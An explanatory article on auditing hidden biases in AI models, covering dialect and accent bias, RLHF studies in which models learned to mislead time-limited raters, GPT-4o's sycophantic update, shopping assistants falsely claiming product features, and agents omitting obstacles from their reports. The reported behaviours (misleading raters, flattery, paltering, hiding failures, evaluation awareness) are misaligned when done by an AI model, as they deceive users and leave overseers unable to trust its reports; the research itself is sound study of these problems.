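Reading a model's explanations can miss a bias, because each explanation covers one decision and the bias may be only a difference in how often the model makes that decision.

Research on dialect showed early on how far a model's explicit statements can differ from its behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. "She be working late", for example, means roughly "She usually works late". They then measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with various adjectives. The association between an adjective and the dialect is

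mean over text pairs of log[P(adjective | dialect) / P(adjective | standard)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect text and 0.1% after the standard one, the log ratio is about 1.1. Someone who read a thousand answers to each text would see the word about three times in the dialect set and once in the standard set, and would probably not notice the difference.

When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the models produced mostly positive words such as "brilliant" and "passionate". UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that the dialect alone led the models to produce negative stereotypes similar to or worse than attitudes recorded in the 1930s, assign speakers less prestigious jobs, and convict them more often.

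Newer models have the same problem with other dialects. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 rated dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing. The models associated more negative adjectives with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English of the same meaning, though the stereotypes differed. For Nigerian Standard English, which indicates the same nationality as Pidgin but has more prestige in Nigeria, the penalty reversed in some contexts. This suggests that the models respond to the prestige of a variety as well as to the speaker's identity.

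A hiring bias that does not appear in a simple test can appear in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate worked with bare prompts but failed when they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

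Karvonen and Marks then intervened inside the models. A language model represents an input as long lists of numbers, and the values along some directions in the space of these numbers vary with the candidate's race or gender. They set these values to a neutral level while the model processed the application, which reduced the differences to below 2.5%. This is evidence that the models used information about race and gender, even though their reasoning did not mention it. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

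The choice of outcome measure can also hide a difference. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and colleagues (2026) had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches in which only the founder's name varied. Over 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It ranked them last less often than other founders, but they were no more likely to win.

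In a hypothetical ranking of five pitches, each founder should come first 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. If founders from one group come first 20% of the time but last only 14% of the time, an auditor who records only first place will miss the difference. The auditor therefore has to compare the whole distribution of ranks.

In further experiments, GPT received the pitches with simulated opinions from biased people. It corrected open prejudice more readily than prejudice worded as neutral business criticism, but its corrections were small in both cases. Botelho and colleagues conclude that the models suppress overt discrimination without really changing how they evaluate people. That explanation fits the results, but the experiments compared only the models' outputs, not their internal processing.

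A speech model can be equally polite to people with different accents but less helpful to some of them. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models on the same requests spoken in six accents. An AI judge found no difference in respectfulness in 88% of comparisons between accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful answers to a Southern British accent and its least helpful to an Eastern European one, a gap of 0.59 points on the judge's scale. Across all three models combined, accent had no significant effect on competence, formality or condescension, so the evidence for a general bias is limited.

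To check the AI judge, the researchers asked 18 people to choose the most and least helpful answers from sets of four, without telling them which accent had prompted each answer. Raters can take part in a paired test this way because they see the versions side by side and the attribute itself cannot influence them.

Having a person approve each decision separately gives much less protection. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems with racial preferences. Participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but mirrored the AI's bias when they received them.

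### Short answers and open answers

The size of a measured bias also depends on the task, so testing only one task can understate it. *VIBE* (2026) compared speech models' responses to different accents in five open-ended tasks. On a set of recordings from 24 speakers, the average difference between accents was 8.25 on the test's scale when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, the smallest difference of the five tasks.

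Multiple-choice tests can miss a bias that appears in free text. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) studied models after quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The prompts stay the same and the model's precision changes, so this is a kind of paired test. The short tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it avoided stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. The open questions could be answered with a stereotype but didn't ask for one. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara gives the example of a landlord asking for advice about late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged.

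The results below are for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Unbiased multiple-choice answers | Stereotypes in open answers, independent judge | Stereotypes in open answers, related judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | about 98% | about 97% | 23.8% | 4.2% |
| 2-bit | about 98% | about 97% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| 1-bit | about 98% | about 97% | 26.6% | 7.8% |

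AI models judged the open-ended answers. One judge, a smaller model from the same family as the model under test, found far fewer stereotypes than a judge from another company. The related judge's figures almost double between the 4-bit and 1-bit compressed versions of the tested model, while the other judge's hardly change.

On a smaller set of answers, two independent judges agreed on 85% of items, and the related judge's verdicts were uncorrelated with those of either. This favours the independent judges, although AI judges, like people, can agree and still be wrong. Ferrara treats the contrast between short and open answers as well established and the effect of compression as provisional. On a second set of open prompts, both judges rated a larger share of answers as biased for the 2-bit version than for the 4-bit version (23.0% against 13.5% for the independent judge). Compression may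 therefore increase bias on some kinds of prompt.

Developers, Ferrara suggests, train models directly to refuse harmful requests and to choose unbiased options, but not to avoid volunteering stereotypes in a long answer. Models may also have seen similar multiple-choice questions in training. A stable average on a multiple-choice test can also hide changes in the answers. Ferrara cites work by Hua and colleagues in which compressing models changed many individual answers, but the changes often cancelled out in the total while results for individual groups shifted widely.

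### When more than one thing changes

A paired test covers only the attributes an auditor thinks of. Someone who tested gender and ethnicity in Rozado's scenarios without recording the candidates' order would have missed the largest effect.

A first name can suggest age, social class or nationality as well as gender or ethnicity, so a difference in a model's responses to two names may have several causes. A name can also be too weak a signal of ethnicity. When Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity field and left only the names, the small difference between ethnic groups disappeared. The models may have been treating the groups equally, or they may not have inferred ethnicity from the names. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, but it does not separate ethnicity from class if most of the names suggest both.

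Changing only the accent of a voice is harder. Many speech synthesisers learned mainly from American English, so their Nigerian or Indian voices may also be of lower quality. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) found signs of this. For recordings of real people, naturalness ratings did not depend significantly on whether the listener shared the speaker's accent. They did once the researchers included synthetic speech, which the researchers suspect was closer to what American listeners expect.

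Pace can also vary with accent. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), changes in speaking speed affected audio models' answers to spoken questions noticeably more than changes in loudness did. The researchers also cloned the voices of three people with American, British and Indian accents and found much the same pattern as with standard synthetic voices. This suggests that the pattern was not specific to one synthetic voice, although cloned voices are also synthetic.

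If an auditor asks listeners to confirm that the voices are equally natural, the listeners may rate a voice lower because of its accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that people associate a foreign accent with lower naturalness. Asking them to judge how human the voice sounded reduced this effect but did not remove it, and native English speakers still penalised strong accents more than Japanese listeners did.

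A more direct control is to measure how much scores change when the voice changes but the accent does not. If two American voices reading the same scripts get scores 0.3 points apart, a 0.3-point gap between one American and one Nigerian voice is no evidence of accent bias. With several voices per accent, the auditor can test whether the gap between accents is larger than the usual gap between voices with the same accent.

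## Whether training on human ratings hides errors from raters

Paired tests and the other audits described so far examine a finished model for errors that raters miss. Training on human ratings may itself produce such errors. Raters make mistakes, the reward model learns to reproduce their judgements, including the mistakes, and RLHF then trains the assistant to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to approve well-argued wrong answers, the assistant can raise its score by arguing better for wrong answers.

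Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the problem with three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | What the developer wants, such as a correct answer | A full test, or careful experts without a time limit |
| Human rating | What people decide in practice | Usually one person with limited time |
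| Training reward | An automatic substitute for the human rating | Usually a reward model |

Developers train an assistant on a reward model's predictions of human ratings because it would cost too much to have people judge every answer during training. They usually check the result with actual human ratings. Neither the predictions nor the ratings directly measure how good the answers are.

### How approval can rise without correctness

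Suppose an assistant is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. They accept 62.5% of its answers overall. If training makes raters accept 70% of the wrong answers and changes nothing else, they accept 75% overall, and a developer who has only the ratings will report an improvement of 12.5 points.

How much of this happens depends on what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Split the training reward into c, the part that depends on correctness, and p, the part that depends on anything else that raters find persuasive. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If c and p are independent and follow normal curves across the original model's answers, the best the model can do under that penalty is to raise the two averages in proportion to their variances:

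gain in c / gain in p = variance of c / variance of p

If the correctness part of the reward, c, and the persuasion part, p, vary equally, half of the increase in reward comes from more correct answers. If the standard deviation of c is a fifth of that of p, only about 4% does. If the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, c is almost constant and nearly all the gain comes from persuasion. The same happens if the assistant lacks the information to find the right answer, because it then cannot raise c. In real rewards, the two parts are not fully separate. Right answers are often easier to argue for, so training for persuasion may also make answers somewhat more correct.

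A model's training reward can rise without the model misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser that scored highly on an automatic metric even though its summaries were barely readable and any reader would have rejected them. Errors become harder for raters to detect only when the raters share the weakness that the model has learned to exploit, so testing whether training hides errors requires human raters.

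### The reading and programming experiments

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Several people had established the correct answers without a time limit. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and a language model, Llama-2-7B, had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems, for which another small model wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

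The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chat assistants. The other came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a rater with a simple rule. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

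Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run their own tests. Each experiment used outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, and the raters didn't know which were which. No rater saw the same question twice, and raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

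| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. To make the false positive rates comparable, the researchers computed them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, the raters had to pick one of two options and were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

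Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible people cannot explain the increase. They rose for 76% of the readers with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% of the programmers, though with only ten programmers the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Reduced effort does not explain the increase either, since the readers used their full three minutes whether or not the model had been trained on ratings, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

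Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one option but ended up supporting the other, which raters noticed. After training, it argued consistently for one option and backed it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on a few tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it had an error that raters could easily find.

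Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it did with the flawed reward. The flaws in that reward therefore seem to have mattered most, since reinforcement learning does not by itself make errors this much harder to see.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work but found a problem in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they point out that the reward models scored arguments about a passage without receiving the passage. They object that the original paper never mentions this. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them.

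The reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. Based on this comparison, 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training data and 86.4% in the validation data no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. When the critics repeated the training with the original code, their models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

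In this experiment, c could hardly grow because the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the assistant usually could not find a correct answer. Training could therefore improve little except how persuasive the answers were.

The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

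Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the assistant reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it received quotations marked as verified or unverified. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

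The critics had changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell which change mattered, so they ran another version that kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared, since they define it as a rising training reward with falling accuracy. That definition is narrow, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the arguments may still have become more convincing without becoming more correct. Only human raters could settle this, and the critics did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward or the full programming experiment, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

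In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately left the passage out of the reward model's input. They argue that real raters rarely have time to check a long passage, so a reward model without it is a fair imitation of them, and that earlier research had also used judges who could not read the passage. They add that shortened inputs are common where developers lack the resources to train on long texts, and that they never prompted or rewarded the models to deceive people. The critics had already pointed out that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that checked quotations.

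Neither side disputes the human judgements. The raters had the passage, yet they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment shows that a model trained on a reward computed without checking facts can become better at misleading people who can check them, at least when they have only three minutes. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the increases of about 24 points in the reading experiments are probably larger than ordinary RLHF would cause. The programming result depends less on missing information, but that experiment used ten students and a hand-written rule instead of a learned reward model.

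The rerun also suggests that the problem is less likely when the assistant can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, because being right is then an easy way to score well. The risk is greater for work that a rater cannot check in the time available, such as a long research report.

### A shop assistant that had the facts

The obvious weakness of the reading experiment is that the model mostly did not know the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied assistants that did. Their test simulates online shopping. The assistant has a table of product features, while the customer can see only the prices and asks for a product with a particular feature. The researchers compared versions of small Llama models from before and after training on immediate user satisfaction. They ran 1,200 scenarios in each of three conditions, with these results for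 Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant's table contained | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

With the three conditions combined, the share of statements that matched the table fell from 71% to 44%. In the ordinary version of the test, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The customer hopes to hear "yes," and an evaluator who cannot see the table cannot tell whether a "yes" is true.

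The false claims also do not seem to come from confusion. Liang and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same statements and used the probability of each answer as an estimate of what the model "believed". They then computed

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and what the assistant told the customer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised it by about 0.29. The probabilities themselves had not become much less accurate. The assistant's statements simply followed them less closely.

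Training also changed which kind of misleading statement harmed customers most. Paltering means saying something true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering reduced the value customers got from their choice by an estimated 0.49 on the study's scale, and after training by 0.89. The estimated reduction from unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before, 0.53 after). Paltering is difficult to audit with a list of false statements, because it need not contain any.

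The classification of paltering is less reliable than the count of false claims, which can be checked against a table. A language model did the classifying, and although it matched the majority verdict of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, the judges agreed very little with one another. The setting is also extreme, since it rewards customers' satisfaction before they can use the product. On two other sets of prompts, about product advice and politics, the same training raised the frequency of misleading language by only 4 to 10 points. Even so, the shopping experiment answers the main objection to the QuALITY study, because the assistant had been told that the feature was missing and still claimed the product had it.

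### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then one of its main models, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a GPT-4o update before releasing it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour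 "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had already admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Each user in the trial rated their own conversations. A user who is told that a poor plan is excellent has no other answers to compare that one with, and may well press thumbs-up. The error is much easier to see across a hundred conversations, where the model praises good and bad plans equally.

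The case is limited evidence about RLHF. OpenAI published no measurements and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the votes. The bias also didn't stay hidden for long, since OpenAI could tell that something was wrong within two days of the full release. The trial and the automatic evaluations had not detected the bias, although experienced people could partly sense it by talking to the model.

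OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good. In August 2025 it said its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic. A developer that measures a bias directly no longer depends on user complaints to detect it.

### Errors of omission

Omissions are harder for raters to notice than flattery or false statements because they leave no words on the page to object to or look up. The rater first has to work out what the answer should have contained, which may require reading the whole source or repeating the work. Even AI reviewers have trouble with omissions. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions.

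The problem is worst in reports from AI agents, which carry out long tasks and then describe what they did. Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, in 100 of 1,000 tasks, works around it each time, and mentions it in only 60 reports. Of the 940 reports that mention no obstacle, 40 should have. These 40 may be identical, word for word, to honest reports on tasks that went smoothly. If they are, d′ is zero for a rater who has only the report, and more care or time won't help.

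Training on human ratings can make errors harder for raters to detect. If people score "I finished the analysis" higher than "I finished the analysis, but one data file was missing and I estimated its contents", a model trained on their scores learns to leave out the missing file and the estimate. Suppose that, of 1,000 such reports, 900 have no problem to disclose, 60 admit a problem and 40 hide one. The 40 would get the same ratings as the 900 and higher ratings than the 60.

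An auditor can measure such omissions by creating an obstacle, such as deleting a file the task requires, and checking whether the agent's report mentions it. OpenAI runs tests of this kind, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes them under the name "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 failed to mention obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did in two of the company's tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles when told to but do not do so reliably by default.

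The new models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, so an average over all the tests would have hidden the change. The rate in everyday use could also differ from the measured rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) lists among the reasons that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. OpenAI could detect this because it could compare the model's account with its actions, which someone rating the account alone could not have done.

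None of this establishes that human ratings caused the omissions, and there is good evidence that omissions can arise without human ratings. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which a program checks the answer. The models had first learned to admit when an attempt failed. Training then rewarded them only for solving puzzles, not for admitting failure.

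The researchers repeated the same training 20 times with different random seeds. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model reported ranged from 26% to 90%. On average the models reported 63% of failures, compared with 68% for the model they started from, and ten of the 20 finished above that starting level. Training did discourage reporting somewhat, because it penalises the whole of a failed response, including the sentence that reports the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting that sentence from the penalty raised the reporting rate by 19 percentage points on average. But follow-ups with up to 20 pairs did not show that the exemption reliably reduced the differences between runs, so the penalty does not explain why they varied so much. The researchers attribute the variation to how weakly the reward constrains reporting,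 which lets small random differences grow during training. In one test, ten runs continued from the same saved state halfway through training, and they ended with reporting rates between 11% and 88%.

Two versions of a model can have the same success rate but differ greatly in how they report failure, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalizing the model for departing from its original behaviour on failed attempts. With the penalty, their smallest models solved fewer puzzles, while a larger one solved slightly more.

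## Finding raters' biases in preference data and reward models

If raters reward something unrelated to quality, an auditor can look for that bias in their votes and in the reward model trained on those votes.

### Adding a feature to the Bradley–Terry model

The basic Bradley–Terry model explains each vote only by the strengths of the two assistants. To find out whether something else sways voters, the auditor adds it to the formula:

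log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ × (x_A − x_B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The feature x could be the length of an answer, the number of headings in it or how much it agrees with the user's opinion. The weight γ (gamma) measures how strongly the votes are associated with that feature.

Suppose x counts doublings of length and γ is 0.4. If two assistants are equally strong and A's answer is twice as long as B's, A wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 59.9% of the votes. At four times the length, it wins 69.0%. An assistant whose strength is 0.4 below its rival's could win half the votes just by writing answers twice as long as its rival's.

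The auditor estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes. This works only if each assistant's answers vary in length. If A always wrote 400 words and B always wrote 200, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked A's answers for their length or for something else.

### Style control on public leaderboards

In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking of this kind under the name "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it adjusts for the length of the answers and for their headings, lists and bold text. Each difference enters as a proportion:

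(x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). Under style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

Length had by far the largest weight. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.249 per standard deviation, so an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. The weights were different in the paper's own experiment, in which ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same base model and people voted on the results. In the first round, lists had the largest weight (0.294), and the weight of length (0.169) was not clearly different from zero. In the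 second round, length had the largest weight (0.394). These estimates are rough because the two rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, but they suggest that an auditor should not borrow weights from another site.

Style control nearly eliminated the gap at the top. In the first round, voters preferred an assistant trained by NVIDIA (1,182 points) to the best one that an agent had trained from the same base model (1,161). With style control, the two scored 1,095 and 1,094.

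A feature's weight also depends on which other features are in the formula. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes comparing 116 models on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
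|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

Bold text, headings and lists tend to occur together and in long answers, so an auditor who tests one of them alone attributes some of the others' effects to it. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell by 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose by 43.

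### Whether longer answers are better

A longer answer may win because it contains a step or a warning that the shorter one lacks. Style control then removes credit that the assistant deserves. Regression cannot distinguish a preference for useful content from a preference for padding, because both can produce the same votes. In the French data, varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than bold text did, but it may simply be a sign of good writing.

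Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that style control makes the ranking agree better with tests that have known answers, as it should if it mainly removed bias. For 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, the rank correlation with the votes was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they used, but none of the drops was statistically significant. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

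The two explanations are hard to separate for one of the assistants in *RSI Arena*. After the first round, the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the votes on its assistant and trained it further. The assistant's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 points below. An answer of 61 tokens leaves little room for explanation, so voters may have had good reason to prefer the longer ones. The formula may also have corrected too little for such a large change in length.

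Randomised rewriting can show how much length itself affects votes. The auditor has someone lengthen an answer without adding information, then shows each voter either the original or the padded version, chosen at random, against the same rival. Because the choice is random, a systematic difference in the votes can come only from the rewriting. Suppose that longer answers win 59.9% of ordinary votes between equally strong assistants, but padding an answer raises its share only from 50% to 52%. Padding then raises the log-odds by 0.08, a fifth of the 0.4 from the regression, and the rest comes from other features that long answers tend to have. Li and colleagues at Chatbot Arena planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

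### Whether raters' judgement shifts as they work

The formula assumes that γ stays the same throughout a rater's shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that it may not. People who label data for AI companies often work fast, with little support, and some read violent or distressing material. Raters under such strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

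If a fraction f of the votes comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the share who choose the comforting answer from p₀ to p₀ + δ, then

observed share = p₀ + f × δ

With p₀ at 50%, f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the comforting answer gets 53% of the votes, no matter how many raters vote. A reward model that fits these votes scores that answer log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher than the alternative. RLHF then multiplies the odds that the assistant gives the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

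Shared working conditions also reduce the information in the votes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All of this is a proposal. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators but little about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured δ, and their illustrative numbers could be far too high. They have planned a pilot study to measure emotional style in three versions of one open model, but a positive result would show only that their measurements work, not that strained raters caused the style.

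A developer with the raters' records could test the idea directly. The number of hours worked is the same for both answers, so if the developer simply added it as another feature, it would cancel in the subtraction. It has to change the weight instead:

γ = γ₀ + γ₁ × hours worked

If the weight of comforting language rose from 0.3 to 0.5 during a shift, raters would choose the comforting answer over an otherwise equal one 62% of the time, up from 57%. The developer should also randomise the order of the prompts. Otherwise, distressing prompts that arrive late in the day could look like a change in the raters.

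### Changing one feature and measuring the reward

The rewriting test also works on a reward model, and it is much easier to run because it needs no voters. The auditor has a language model rewrite each answer so that only one feature changes, scores both versions with the reward model, and averages the differences. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rise of 0.4 in the reward means that the model predicts 59.9% of people will prefer the new version.

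The rewriter may change other things too. Suppose it lengthens an answer, which adds 0.5 to the reward, and also corrects a few clumsy phrases, which adds 0.3. Comparing the new version with the original would put the effect of length at 0.8. *RATE* (2024) therefore has the rewriter shorten the long version again. Both rewritten versions contain the corrected phrases, so their rewards differ by 0.5, the effect of length alone. The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes have the same effect on the reward whether it is lengthening or shortening.

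In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to exaggerate one of five features at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges, and had three people compare each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people more than half the time.

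People shared some of these preferences, including the one for lists, so disagreement about lists was only about 15%. The general language models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the majority votes of three people.

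The preference for lists seems to have come from the training data, where raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models still favoured it far more than people did.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, on questions with known answers. They found that efforts to remove the well-known bias towards long answers had gone too far. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers to school mathematics problems, but several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

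All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The position of an answer in a list of options also had an effect of 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues tested for agreement with the user by adding a suggestion from the user to the prompt. They used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help.

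| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best model abandoned a correct answer in about a quarter of cases. Training an assistant on such a reward encourages it to tell users that they are right, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

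### Features that nobody has listed

These tests cover only the features that an auditor thinks of. The auditor can find others with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a reward model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The auditor reads the texts that activate a feature, names it, and looks up its weight in the reward.

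The names given to features can mislead. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature with a positive weight as "guidance and support". The texts that activate it include "Take care!" and an offer to help with something else, so the feature may partly reward a polite ending. An auditor could check by adding such endings to answers and measuring the change in reward.

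A language model can also describe why raters chose one answer over another. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), models such as GPT-4o pick the likely reasons from a list of 25 that includes clarity and conciseness. Other methods let the model write its own descriptions. In either case these reasons are only guesses, so the auditor has to check them on fresh votes, as in a residual audit. A feature that passes still needs a rewriting test to show that it causes the preference.

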